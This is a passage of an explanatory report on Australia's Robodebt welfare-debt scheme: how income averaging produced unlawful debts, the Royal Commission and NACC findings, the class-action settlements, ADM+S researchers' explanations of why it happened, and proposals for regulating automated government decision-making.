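# ADM+S research on Robodebt and automated welfare decisions in Australia

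## What was Robodebt, and what is ADM+S?

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme in which, between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government told hundreds of thousands of current and former welfare recipients that they owed it money. The government calculated the alleged debts from tax records, mostly automatically, using a method that had no legal basis. Many of these people owed less than the government claimed, or nothing.

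ADM+S is a research centre based at RMIT University in Melbourne. Its full name is the ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society. It studies automated decision-making (ADM), the use of computer systems, from simple rules to machine learning, to make or help make decisions about people. The sociologist Paul Henman leads the centre's research on social services, and Robodebt is the case he has written about most persistently.

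### How the scheme worked

Centrelink, the government service that pays social security benefits, adjusts many payments according to what a person earns each fortnight. Recipients report those earnings themselves, while employers report income to the Australian Taxation Office. From 2004, Centrelink routinely compared the two sets of records by computer and found roughly 300,000 discrepancies a year. Checking a case by hand took time and money, so staff investigated only the riskiest-looking cases, about 20,000 a year, and Robodebt was a cheap way to pursue the rest.

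It started from the same match of records. When the figures suggested an overpayment, Centrelink wrote to the person by post, email or online account. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025), the letter referred to a difference between the tax office's income information and Centrelink's, and asked the recipient to check, confirm or update the figures. According to the summary of the report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the scheme covered income from as far back as the 2010–11 financial year, so a person might need payslips from a casual job that had ended years earlier.

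If the person supplied no other figures, the government used income averaging. It spread the tax office's total evenly across the fortnights of the period and treated the result as the person's earnings in each one. It then recalculated the benefit on that assumed income, and the difference from what Centrelink had paid became a debt. Justice Jonathan Beach, in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), stresses that a recipient's failure to explain the discrepancy was enough to create such a debt. The government has the onus of proving a welfare debt, but under Robodebt the recipient had to disprove it.

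Recovery followed. The government deducted money from later benefit payments, intercepted tax refunds, took funds from bank accounts and sent debt collectors.

### Why averaging produced false debts

Social security law sets the rate of many benefits by the income a person actually earned or received in a fortnight. Averaging gives the right result for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight of the year. For anyone else, it can shift earnings from fortnights when they worked to fortnights when they did not.

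A simple example, with benefit rules invented to keep the sums easy, shows the size of the error. Suppose the full benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200. A person earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights and claims nothing. The job then ends, and the person earns nothing for the next 13 fortnights and correctly receives A$600 in each.

| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights out of work |
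|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Benefit received | None claimed | A$600 |
| Earnings after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | No claim to assess | A$200 |
| Alleged overpayment | None | A$400 |

The year's income is A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. That is A$800 above the threshold, so the calculated benefit drops by A$400 to A$200. The person received A$600 in each of 13 fortnights, so the alleged overpayment is A$400 × 13 = A$5,200, although the true debt is zero.

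Averaging can also miss real overpayments. Under the same invented rules, a person who stays on benefit all year and earns A$400 every second fortnight should lose A$100 of benefit in each of those fortnights, or A$1,300 in total. Averaged over the year, the earnings are A$200 a fortnight, which would not reduce the benefit at all. If Centrelink had paid the full A$600 throughout, averaging would have missed the A$1,300 overpayment.

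In a report for the Royal Commission, Peter Whiteford, a professor of social policy at the Australian National University, examined how often recipients had steady earnings. His article in The Conversation, *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, explained that income averaging in effect assumed stable earnings across a whole year, which is unlikely for people outside standard full-time work. Students were especially exposed because the academic and tax years do not coincide, and a summer job or first full-time post can fall in the same tax year as months of study. Whiteford had raised the problem in 2017. He told ANU Reporter, in *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*, that his reaction then was "they can't possibly have done that".

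### From the 2015 budget to the Amato case

The Department of Human Services, which ran Centrelink at the time, devised the scheme, and the government adopted it in the May 2015 budget. It was part of a package that was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years, with most of the savings coming from the scheme. A pilot began that year, with staff processing cases by hand. In July 2016 the department began replacing staff with an online system, the Online Compliance Intervention. By the end of 2016 the system could send an estimated 20,000 notices a week, which matched the number of cases staff had previously investigated in a year.

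*Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview of the inquiry by the financial regulator APRA, notes that criticism was already heavy by the end of 2016. The department carried on for almost three more years, even though the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which then reviewed welfare decisions, repeatedly rejected averaging as a basis for a debt.

The scheme ended after a Federal Court case that Victoria Legal Aid brought on behalf of Deanna Amato. In November 2019 the government agreed to orders that her averaged debt was unlawful, so the judge did not have to rule on a contested argument about the method. That same month the government announced that it would no longer raise debts based on averaging alone, and in May 2020 it promised to refund 470,000 debts.

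According to Beach, the Commonwealth unlawfully asserted debts of at least A$1.763 billion against about 433,000 people, an average of roughly A$4,100 each. It recovered about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them.

### What the Royal Commission found

In August 2022, a new government set up a Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry. Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, led it and reported on 7 July 2023. That day, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's statement *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* quoted its central finding that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

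The most damaging findings, which Beach reproduces at length, concern what officials knew before the scheme began. In late 2014 lawyers inside the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that averaging might be inconsistent with the legislation. Policy staff there added that a debt calculated this way might be wrong. In February 2015 a briefing to ministers included the department's view that the proposal would need a change in the law. Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services and later prime minister, signed the briefing on 20 February.

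By 3 March the legal warning was gone, and the version of the proposal prepared for Cabinet claimed that no legislation was necessary. It did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way of assessing income would stay the same. Holmes found that Morrison knew the plan still relied on averaging and failed to ask why the legal position had reversed. She found that, as a result, Cabinet approved the scheme on misleading information.

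Holmes concluded that by the beginning of 2017 it was apparent that the scheme was unfair, cruel and probably illegal, and that the government should then have dropped it or changed it drastically. Instead, Alan Tudge, the Minister for Human Services, used information about individual recipients in the media to discourage criticism, which Holmes called an abuse of power. She also found that officials' deception had shaped the report of the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigated the scheme that year.

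Beach refers to many documented cases of deaths connected with a Robodebt. In its *Report* (2023), the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme made 57 recommendations. Most were about budget procedure, legal advice and the treatment of recipients, and two were specifically about automation.

### Settlements and compensation

Katherine Prygodicz and others sued the Commonwealth in November 2019, in a class action that has produced two settlements. The court approved the first in June 2021. It is often reported as worth A$1.8 billion, but most of that was refunds and cancelled debts, and the new money was about A$112 million. Services Australia's *Robodebt class action settlement* describes these new payments as similar to the interest people could have earned on the money they had paid back.

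The Royal Commission then brought to light thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. Two members of the class, Nathan Knox and David Mandell, applied in 2024 to reopen the settlement. They wanted to add a claim of misfeasance in public office, which requires proof that an official knew an act was unlawful, or was recklessly indifferent to whether it was, and knew of or disregarded the likely harm. The parties reached a new agreement in 2025, and Beach approved it on 23 June 2026. He thought the misfeasance claim was strongest for the period after the start of 2017, but no court has ruled on it, and the Commonwealth settled without admitting liability.

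The Commonwealth will pay up to A$548.5 million on top of the 2021 sum. Of this, A$475 million is for compensation, up to A$60 million for running the payment scheme and A$13.5 million for legal costs. SBS News reported in *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) that about 125,000 people registered, and put Robodebt's total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. That total appears to be the sum of the two headline settlement figures. If so, much of it is money the government never had any right to collect.

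Claimants can choose a fixed payment or an individual assessment. People who repaid some or all of a false debt can take A$1,750 without giving further evidence. Those who paid nothing, or who turned out to owe at least as much as they had paid, can take A$1,000 if they show some other loss. An individual assessment takes longer but can lead to a larger payment, including up to A$50,000 for a psychiatric illness and up to A$20,000 for distress and similar harm resulting from a financial loss. If a Robodebt contributed to a person's death, relatives and others close to that person can claim for their own psychiatric illness. People who received a letter and then supplied their own income figures, so that averaging played no part in their debt, get nothing.

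Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, last updated on 21 October 2026, gives the payment timetable of Gordon Legal, the law firm that ran the class action and now administers the money. The firm expects to make fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027, and to begin paying individually assessed claims in mid-2028. In September 2026 parliament passed a law to protect the payments from specified income tests and recovery rules, according to OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026). An exemption from income tax is to follow by mid-2027, according to the Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax*.

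One dispute is still before the courts. Omni Bridgeway, which helped finance the reopened case, asked for a commission of A$71.25 million from the compensation money, and Beach allowed A$35 million. Caulfield (2026) reported in August, in *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*, that the company is appealing.

### Proceedings against individuals

Nobody has faced criminal charges over the scheme's design or operation. The Australian Public Service Commission's disciplinary inquiries, which ended in September 2024, led to fines and demotions. The Royal Commission had also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which at first declined to investigate them. It reversed that decision in February 2025, after its inspector found a conflict of interest in how the decision was made.

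The National Anti-Corruption Commission published its report on 11 March 2026 (*NACC publishes investigation report into Robodebt referrals*, 2026). It found that two former officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell intentionally misled officers of the Department of Social Services in 2015 while they were preparing the Cabinet submission, and Serena Wilson intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017 (*Operation Myrtleford executive summary*). The commission cleared the other four, including Morrison. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because key admissions from its hearings are not admissible in a criminal trial and the remaining evidence was not strong enough to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt.

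### ADM+S and Paul Henman

ADM+S opened in 2020, after averaging had ended and before the first settlement. The Australian Research Council (the "ARC" in the centre's full name), a government body that funds university research, pays for it under a programme for large, long-running centres. RMIT runs the centre with partner universities, and its researchers come from the humanities and social sciences, law and computer science. Its four focus areas are social services, health, transport, and news and media.

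Henman works at the University of Queensland, one of the centre's partners, and has degrees in sociology, social policy, computer science and education. According to his ADM+S profile, *Paul Henman*, he has studied digital technology in social policy and public administration for more than two decades, and before that he worked in the Australian Public Service. His book *Governing Electronically* came out in 2010, five years before Robodebt began, and he published his first paper on the scheme before the centre was founded.

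## Why did Robodebt happen, according to Paul Henman?

Henman blames Robodebt on the people who ran the government and sees the computer system as a tool they used. The subtitle of his 2025 article on the scheme is "why Robodebt was not a techno-failure". This is somewhat hard to reconcile with his first paper on it, eight years earlier, which listed many faults in the technology.

That first paper, *The computer says ‘DEBT’*, dates from 2017, while Centrelink was still sending the letters. In it, Henman examined how well the algorithm performed, how it changed administration, what it did to people, and its politics. He had no access to the code, so he relied on press reports, inquiries by the Senate and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, and his knowledge of Centrelink from two decades of research. He noted that outsiders can usually study a government algorithm only through its reported effects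 and what officials and others say about it.

This method has limits, because much of what Henman reports about Centrelink's internal instructions comes from leaks and anonymous staff. Press coverage was also unreliable in places. Noonan's *#RoboDebt's failures* quotes a finding, apparently the Ombudsman's, that the department's poor communication had caused "confusion and inaccuracy" in public statements by journalists and non-government organisations. However, Henman was right about the central legal point two years before the government conceded it in court.

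### Two errors in the calculation

The algorithm was supposed to find people whom Centrelink had overpaid. Henman concluded that it did not do this reliably, because people who had reported their income correctly and received exactly what the law allowed still ended up with debts. The two causes were income averaging and mismatched employers' names.

Suppose a student earned A$10,000 at a café and reported the job to Centrelink under the name on the shopfront, while the owner reported the same wages to the tax office under the company's registered name. Because the names differed, the system could count one job as two and put the student's income at A$20,000.

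This error could affect someone with perfectly steady wages, whom averaging would not have harmed. Henman pointed out that a more sophisticated algorithm could have recognised the two names as one organisation. Better programming could not have fixed averaging, because a yearly total does not show which fortnights a person worked. Someone has to get that information from payslips or the employer.

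Henman's evidence for the name error was a single ABC report, and he did not estimate how often the error occurred. Averaging was certainly widespread. *Debt by design* (Whiteford, 2021) reported that nearly 70 per cent of the debts involved full or partial averaging.

Henman also briefly mentioned a finding that seems to contradict him. In April 2017, the Ombudsman reported that the system calculated correctly when it had the right data, and substituted averages when data were missing. That finding concerned the calculation, while Henman compared the result with the Social Security Act. By that standard, averaging a yearly income is wrong even if the software makes no arithmetic errors. The Ombudsman's report also needs some caution, since the Royal Commission later found that officials' deception had shaped it.

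### What automation did to Centrelink's procedures

Henman argues that automation can speed up an agency's existing processes and also change the principles on which it works. He identified five such changes at Centrelink.

Staff stopped checking possible overpayments before Centrelink raised a debt, and managers told them not to intervene even when they suspected a debt was wrong. Staff in offices and call centres had instructions to send people who disputed a debt back to the website, even if the website did not work for them.

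Robodebt reduced contact with recipients to an online form, and they could confirm, correct or contest their income only in the ways the form allowed. They had to appeal through a new web page and could not hand their appeal to an officer. The page was reportedly out of order at times and hard to follow when it worked.

If a person did not respond to the letter within 21 days, the system treated them as guilty, raised the debt and began recovery. Some people never saw the letter. By March 2017 the department had issued 217,403 notices, and it acknowledged that more than 6,500 of them, about 3 per cent, had gone to outdated addresses. This may be because many of the people under review no longer received any payment and so had little reason to tell Centrelink that they had moved. Whiteford's article reports that such people accounted for 52 per cent of the reviews that produced a debt between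 2016 and 2019.

The department also added a 10 per cent surcharge. Social security law permits this when a person has been uncooperative, but the system imposed it on anyone who did not respond or did not give a "reasonable excuse" through the form. Henman described all this as a reversal of "innocent until proven guilty". The phrase suits the surcharge, which was a penalty, although it comes from criminal law and a welfare debt is a civil matter.

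Robodebt shifted the onus of proof to recipients, who had to document income from as long as six years earlier, although Centrelink's own advice was to keep such records for six months. Sometimes Centrelink already held the evidence, but staff were not allowed to use it. Deanna Amato's case, which eventually ended the scheme, shows how little work it would have taken the department to check a debt. According to Whiteford, her alleged debt was just over A$3,200. After she went to court, Centrelink obtained the information from her employers and reduced the debt to A$1.48.

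Finally, Centrelink withheld information. It did not explain how it had calculated a debt, and it did not clearly tell people that the figure could be wrong or how to contest it. It reportedly refused some people copies of the evidence in their own files.

None of these changes was a programming error. The department could have automated the record matching and still had officers check each result, accept payslips over the counter or telephone employers. That would have cost money, and one purpose of the scheme was to reduce operating costs.

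### The harm and the government's defence

Centrelink's clients have by definition been short of money, and they are more likely than others to have a disability or a mental illness. The Senate inquiry reported that once repayments began, some could no longer afford travel or food for their children. Others felt pressured to repay by credit card, and so paid interest on money they might never have owed. Centrelink had recorded that some clients were vulnerable and needed particular care, but the system put them through the same process as everyone else until a later update corrected this. Henman cites press reports of one man whose death by suicide was allegedly linked to the stress. His mother said that Centrelink knew about his mental health problems and that the algorithm "did not pick up on that".

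Ministers presented Robodebt as a way to protect the integrity of the welfare budget, and they stood by it when complaints began. In January 2017 Alan Tudge, the minister responsible for Centrelink, said, "The system is working and we will continue with that system". Kathryn Campbell, who headed the Department of Human Services, tried to blame recipients for the problems. She refused to meet the staff union or the Australian Council of Social Service, the main national body for welfare organisations. When a Senate committee criticised the scheme in June 2017, the government's own senators wrote a dissenting report.

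The law required the government to prove a debt even when a person had not replied to its letters, and a missing reply does not prove what someone earned in a particular fortnight. Terry Carney, a law professor who then sat on the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, gave five decisions on these lines between April and September 2017. Whiteford quotes him as calling the question "kind of kindergarten law". The defence of averaging was that the department used it only when a person had not supplied better figures. This makes some sense, since recipients do have to report their income, and many who answered the letters corrected the record.

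Henman thought the defensive response to complaints stemmed from Robodebt's political origins. A government that had attacked public debt while in opposition announced the scheme as a large budget saving, so admitting a flaw would have been politically damaging. He wrote that the scheme was "born as a political actor, but clothed in technical efficiency and objectivity".

### From the 2017 paper to "not a techno-failure"

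By 2020 Henman was writing more generally about who should be held responsible for automated mistakes. In a passage quoted by the University of Queensland, he lists the machine, its creators, the coders and the managers who chose to use it, but does not say which of them is responsible. In 2023 he made a personal submission to the Royal Commission and also contributed to the ADM+S submission.

Henman's fullest statement on responsibility for Robodebt is his 2025 article in the *Australian Journal of Social Issues*, "Robodebt cultures and useful idiots: why Robodebt was not a techno-failure". As its title indicates, he attributes Robodebt to culture rather than to a failure of technology. Carney (2026), now an associate investigator at ADM+S, summarises the argument in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, where he says "useful idiots" refers to an "overly responsive"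 public service culture. Henman took "overly responsive" from a report that Andrew Podger, a former head of the Australian Public Service Commission, wrote for the inquiry.

Overly responsive officials are so eager to deliver what a minister wants that they give less frank advice. ANU Policy Brief's *Making sense of Robodebt’s failures is key to cultural reform* reports that the Royal Commission similarly found that some senior public servants had put ministers' wishes ahead of the public's interests. The legal warning disappeared before the proposal reached Cabinet, which fits this pattern well.

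The claim that Robodebt was "not a techno-failure" is consistent with the technical faults Henman listed in 2017, provided the claim is about causes. Those faults included an employer-name error and a web page that stopped working. If faults like these had caused the disaster, better software should have ended it. But Whiteford's chronology records that the department replaced the system in February 2017, with clearer letters and an easier website, and again between 2018 and 2019. Both replacements left the burden of proof on recipients and kept income averaging, the rule that made the debts unlawful.

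The title is harder to reconcile with Henman's argument in the 2017 paper that algorithms are both technical and social, and that the two sides are difficult to separate. On that view, it is odd to attribute a failure to one side only. He also insisted that automating a process changes it, and at Centrelink it changed the scale. According to Senate figures cited by Whiteford, "debt interventions" rose from 20,000 in 2015–16 to nearly 800,000 the following year. Officials averaging incomes with a calculator would have broken the same law, but they could not have done it to so many people.

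Henman differs here from technologists who also say the technology was not to blame. Anton van den Hengel, director of the Centre for Augmented Reasoning, argued in the centre's *Robodebt Needed More AI, Not Less* (2023) that the scheme involved no AI, only ordinary human decisions applied at scale. He was right that it involved no AI. The Royal Commission, as quoted in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, described a rigid set of business rules that could not depart from predefined actions. But van den Hengel treats automation as multiplying decisions that people would have made anyway. Henman's five changes suggest that automation altered the decisions themselves, since an officer with a payslip in hand might well have decided differently.

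### Rival explanations

*The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (Murray, Cheong and Paterson, 2023) puts the algorithm at the centre, but it recommends a strong culture of ethics and accountability within institutions, which is close to Henman's own diagnosis. Tapani Rinta-Kahila, who works at the same university as Henman, goes further. He told Context that schemes of this kind are "inherently problematic" because even a sophisticated algorithm cannot deal with matters as sensitive as welfare. That may be a good reason to keep people involved, but it does not explain why Robodebt used a calculation that the law did not allow.

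The most detailed technical account comes from three information-systems researchers, Clarke, Michael and Abbas (2024), who call the scheme an information systems failure in *Robodebt*. They write that the department relied on a "digital persona", the set of records it held about a person, in place of the person, and that its computers drew inferences from those records, then made decisions and acted on them automatically. Most of their disagreement with Henman is over the label, because they also describe more than a failure of technology. Their definition of an information system includes the politicians and public servants who sponsored the project, the people who used it, and those it affected without their taking part, whom they call "usees". They do give more weight than Henman's title does to how the system was designed.

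One psychological explanation is automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output over one's own judgement. Monash Lens' *Automation, uncertainty, and the Robodebt scheme* raises it to explain why many people recognised the flaws but did not challenge the results. It fits Centrelink's frontline staff poorly, because Henman's sources describe officers who suspected that debts were wrong but had orders not to stop them. Some went to the press despite warnings that leaking could be a criminal offence.

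Whiteford's explanation is the closest to Henman's. He argues that the fault lay in the policy itself, and he calls the result intentional. He contrasts Robodebt with well-known policy failures such as the cost overruns of the Sydney Opera House. In most of those cases, a defensible plan went wrong in implementation. Noonan had seen Robodebt this way in its early days, as a project that could have been a significant success. Whiteford argues that it could not have been, because the government was trying to recover money that the law did not entitle it to.

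Henman traces the motive to the budget. Both main parties treated the deficit as a test of competence, and welfare was the largest item of federal spending, at about 35 per cent. The department also had its own reason to seek savings. Centrelink's computers needed an upgrade, which has cost more than A$1 billion since 2015–16, and the government had said that savings elsewhere in the welfare portfolio would offset the cost. Whiteford suggests that Robodebt was arguably part of how the government paid for the upgrade. Technology was a "screen" that made the savings look like efficiency.

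The word "intentional" needs some care. Whiteford was writing in 2021, when the evidence of what officials knew went back only to 2017. The earlier warnings that the Royal Commission uncovered strengthen his case against the department. But Cabinet had been misled, so the ministers who voted for the scheme did not all intend the same thing. Whiteford was puzzled that such a proposal had survived the government's long-established checks on budget measures. Henman's explanation helps explain why it did, because those checks depend on officials who are willing to give ministers bad news.

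The phrase "useful idiots" is open to challenge because it usually describes people who serve a cause without grasping its real purpose. In *Ignoring harm, saving face*, Hannah and Botterill (2025) studied the evidence given to the Royal Commission and concluded that many public servants in both departments knew the scheme was illegal or inaccurate, or had direct evidence of it. Senior executives went to great lengths to avoid acknowledging this or having it written down. They cast doubt on legal and policy advice, spread misleading accounts inside their agencies and sidelined colleagues who raised concerns. Hannah and Botterill call this strategic ignorance, and in a passage quoted by RealKM (2025) they describe it as "something more than a blindspot".

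Strategic ignorance and over-responsiveness can occur together, since an official who wants to please a minister has good reason not to learn that the minister's scheme is unlawful. But an official who keeps a legal warning out of the files deserves much less sympathy than one caught up in a bad culture, who may deserve some. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's findings of intentional deception support the harsher judgement for at least two of those involved.

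## What would make automated government decisions lawful and accountable?

Terry Carney argues first that when Centrelink claims someone owes a debt, it needs evidence that the debt exists and of how large it is, whether an officer or a computer calculates the amount. Carney ruled on Robodebt cases as a tribunal member in 2017 and published the full argument in *The New Digital Future for Welfare* (2018). His later work, and the submissions he and Henman wrote with colleagues at ADM+S, address the harder problem of how to stop an unlawful system before it affects hundreds of thousands of people.

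### Why an averaged income could not prove a debt

Nobody bears a formal onus of proof in Australian social security. The Full Federal Court held in 1984, in *McDonald v Director-General of Social Security*, that the decision-maker must instead be "satisfied" of the relevant facts. Carney argues that if an official is considering whether to cancel a pension and the evidence is inconclusive, the pension continues. A welfare debt exists only where legislation creates it and Centrelink decides to raise it, so if the evidence for a debt is inconclusive, there is no debt. Carney says Centrelink therefore bears a "practical" onus, even when the recipient never replies.

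The data-matching law allowed Centrelink to act on a discrepancy after giving the person 28 days to respond. But failing to respond could create a debt only for an overpayment that arose during those 28 days, and Robodebt covered payments made years earlier.

Carney gave two reasons why an average could not satisfy a decision-maker. First, for someone with irregular work, the same yearly total is consistent with almost any debt between zero and the amount alleged. Second, averaging ignored the credits that some recipients could build up and use to offset later earnings. In cases the Ombudsman examined, better information cut one debt from A$2,203.24 to A$332.21 and reduced two others, of A$3,777.43 and A$5,874.53, to zero.

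The other reason is the *Briginshaw* principle, named after a High Court case. A civil claim needs proof only on the balance of probabilities, but the more serious the allegation or its consequences, the stronger the evidence must be. Carney thought that telling welfare recipients they were in debt was serious enough, financially and morally, to require much stronger evidence than an average.

*McDonald* did give the government a possible argument. It allows a decision-maker to draw an unfavourable inference when a person alone knows certain facts and does not produce them, and recipients presumably know more than Centrelink about their old jobs. But Centrelink could require employers to hand over pay records and banks to hand over statements, and it stopped using those powers under Robodebt. An inference that someone had earned something would still not show how much, or when. The 2019 orders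 in Deanna Amato's case were consistent with Carney's view. The decision to raise the debt was legally irrational because there was no evidence capable of proving it.

### Why winning an appeal changed so little

In his 2026 article, Carney counts about 210 decisions at the first level of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal that found Robodebt unlawful. The government did not appeal any of them. Hearings at that level were private and the tribunal did not publish its reasons, so each ruling helped only the person who had brought the case. An appeal to the second level would have produced a public ruling that the department would have had to apply to everyone. Citing the Royal Commission, Carney concludes that the government did not appeal for this reason. His earlier chapter *The Automated Welfare State* (2023) says the government "gamed" the tribunal.

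Few people reached the tribunal. Carney calculates that one in every 2,000 Robodebts did, or about 400 cases. He uses the Royal Commission's count of 794,000 debts against 526,000 people. The class action's figure is lower, at about 433,000 people, but the share would be tiny on either count. Recipients first had to ask the original decision-maker to reconsider, and then go to an internal review officer. The department had added the first of these steps without any basis in legislation. It also delayed or refused to issue the formal decision that people needed in order to appeal.

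Parliament has since closed some of these gaps. The Administrative Review Tribunal, which replaced the old tribunal in 2024, can publish anonymised reasons and send important cases to a senior panel whose rulings its other members must take into account. Its president must report recurring problems to ministers and agencies, and an agency has three months to explain what it has done about them. Carney thinks this largely ends the gaming. But the new tribunal is not especially open. It had finalised 4,358 social security cases by the end of June 2025 and published 104 decisions in such cases by the end of July. Its second-level social security hearings are no longer public. It also cannot make an agency fix a problem that affects people who have not appealed.

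### Algorithmic grey holes

Some automated steps produce nothing that a person can appeal against. ADM+S researcher Georgia van Toorn and Carney use the term "algorithmic grey holes" for situations like this, where people affected by an algorithm have no effective legal remedy.

The Job Seeker Classification Instrument, which Carney discusses at length, is a statistical tool that predicts how likely an unemployed person is to stay out of work. The prediction determines which stream of employment services they enter. Some streams offer little more than self-service, while others are well funded. The person must then meet the stream's requirements to keep their benefit. However, the High Court held in 1990 that a reviewable decision must generally be "final or operative and determinative", and placement in a stream is only a step towards such a decision. The formula is secret, and there are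 no published figures on how often it is wrong. In May 2026 the government announced that it would replace the tool.

A different obstacle arises when a private company runs the software. Weatherall, Bello y Villarino and colleagues (2024), in *Joint Parliamentary Committee of Public Accounts and Audit Inquiry into Public Sector AI Use*, describe the case of O'Brien, who asked the New South Wales housing authorities how they had calculated a rent subsidy. A supplier called Northgate ran the calculation on its own servers, but the department formally made the decision. The law therefore did not treat the work as contracted out, so the department had no duty to secure a right of access to Northgate's information. The source code was also commercially sensitive, and O'Brien could not get access to the calculation.

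Carney would exempt some automated steps from appeal. If an algorithm only chooses which recipients an investigator should look at, he would deny an individual right of review, because the choice does no more harm than if a human investigator had made it. He would still want a regulator to test the algorithm for bias. He admits that it is hard to find legal wording that separates such steps from those that should be open to appeal, and parliament has not yet broadened the definition of a decision.

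### What the Royal Commission and ADM+S proposed

The Royal Commission published a submission from ADM+S (2023) on 1 March 2023, four months before its final report. Recommendations 17.1 and 17.2 of that report are the two that deal with automation. ADM+S went further than the Royal Commission in two later submissions, one to a parliamentary inquiry into public sector AI in October 2024 and the other to the Attorney-General's Department in early 2025.

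| Subject | Royal Commission (17.1 and 17.2) | ADM+S (2024 and 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal framework | Consider legislation for a consistent framework covering automation in government services | Binding rules for all technical systems, whether or not they use AI |
| People affected | A clear path to review, and a plain-language explanation on departmental websites | Action on errors across a whole system as well as in single cases |
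| Access to the workings | Business rules and algorithms open to independent experts | "Qualified" transparency, with requirements built into the purchase of systems |
| Before a system starts | No specific requirement | Checks in advance |
| Oversight | Consider a body with power to monitor and audit | An independent body that monitors and also enforces |

The Royal Commission said that reviews, explanations and access to algorithms "should" accompany automation, but it asked the government only to "consider" a new legal framework and an oversight body. It did not propose giving this body the power to order an agency to stop.

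ADM+S wants the rules to cover systems that are not AI because, as Weatherall and colleagues put it, the rules should govern "the government practice, not the particular technology". They think the line between AI and ordinary automation is unclear and doesn't matter to the person affected. The job-seeker tool used conventional statistics, and they understood that its successor used machine learning for the same purpose. The labels are also unreliable. Carney called Robodebt a "machine-learning method" in 2018, but by 2026 he thought it was a stretch even to call it automated decision-making. A law limited to AI might not have covered Robodebt.

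The case for going beyond administrative law is that courts and tribunals mostly examine one final decision at a time, after someone complains, while agencies increasingly use automation earlier, to sort people into categories or choose whom to investigate. Weatherall and colleagues found many systems that could already run without human involvement, even though officials still made the final decision. An agency could remove those officials without buying new software or telling anyone outside. Catching such a change requires checks before the system starts and monitoring afterwards. The centre therefore asks for both "ex-ante control" and active monitoring in *Call for a more comprehensive regulatory framework for automated decision-making* (2025), the summary of its 2025 submission.

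Weatherall and colleagues considered enforcement important because the federal government already had plenty of guidance. In 2024 the policy of the Digital Transformation Agency, which advises government on technology, required agencies only to name accountable officials and publish a general statement about AI. Agencies had only to "consider" finding out where they were using AI. The United States government, by comparison, had a compulsory inventory with 710 entries, and Canada required structured risk assessments. Weatherall and colleagues suggested that the Australian rules were weak because no federal body had the power, or perhaps the will, to impose stronger ones. The Digital Transformation Agency could only advise, and the Ombudsman could investigate but not direct. The researchers proposed a coordinating body with authority over the whole federal government.

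They also asked for public participation with legal force, both on democratic grounds and because the people who will have to use a system can point out faults before the money is spent. The O'Brien case shows the reason for the 2025 proposal on purchasing systems. A department that has not secured access to a supplier's information when it signs the contract may be unable to explain its own decisions later.

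ADM+S researchers disagree about how much transparency to require. Carney co-wrote the 2025 submission, which asks for "qualified" transparency, but in 2026 he argued that transparency in welfare should be unqualified. He wrote that anyone should be able to obtain the code on request, and that the government should build its own software if no company will sell it on those terms. Access to the code would have helped in O'Brien's case. For Robodebt, though, the key fact was the use of averaging, which one sentence in a letter could have disclosed without anyone seeing the code.

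Weatherall and colleagues favour regulation that becomes stricter as the risk rises, while Carney opposes risk categories in welfare. He cites Services Australia's error in dividing people's earnings between benefit fortnights when a pay period overlapped two of them. Each mistake was small, so a risk test might have rated the decisions as safe, yet the error produced at least 100,000 overpayments and underpayments. He wants regulators to look at the harms people experience, including lost time and loss of control. But this example is mainly an argument against assessing one decision at a time. A risk test should have caught the error if it considered the whole system and multiplied a small error by the number of people affected.

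### Where the law stands

In its November 2023 response to the Royal Commission, the government committed to considering law reform to create a consistent framework for automated decision-making, as the Law Council of Australia's *Use of Automated Decision-making by Government* (2025) notes. But the government refused to end the automatic exemption of cabinet documents from freedom of information requests. Carney warns that a future government could therefore keep the details of a similar scheme secret by confining them to cabinet papers.

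A year later the Attorney-General's Department issued a consultation paper, *Use of automated decision-making by government*. According to the department's page *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025), officials spoke with 46 stakeholders between 13 November 2024 and 15 January 2025. The Law Council called the paper "robust and thoughtful". ADM+S thought it too narrow, and Carney objected that its questions covered transparency and safeguards but not who would monitor or enforce them. He also considered its question about how to balance transparency against the protection of sensitive business information the wrong one for welfare.

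Several smaller changes have gone ahead. In December 2025 the Digital Transformation Agency strengthened its AI policy, which now requires agencies to assign responsibility for each use of AI and to assess its risks. Drafting guidance from March 2026 covers whether an Act permits a computer to make a particular decision. Parliament has also amended the disability insurance law to let computers take certain administrative actions and to require notices to tell people when this has happened. Clear legislative authority prevents disputes about who made a decision, but it would not have made Robodebt lawful, because authority to use a computer does not allow an agency to raise a debt without evidence.

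From 10 December 2026, privacy policies must disclose when a computer program uses personal information to make, or substantially help to make, decisions that could significantly affect someone. When this requirement was still in a bill, Weatherall and colleagues doubted that such general statements would help anyone understand a particular decision.

On 20 July 2026 the government said it would develop a framework for automated decisions by federal agencies, in work led by the Attorney-General. Carney found too little detail in the announcement to be optimistic. In September the independent MP Kate Chaney put forward her own bill, which would need government votes to pass the House of Representatives.

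### Efficiency, delay and structural causes

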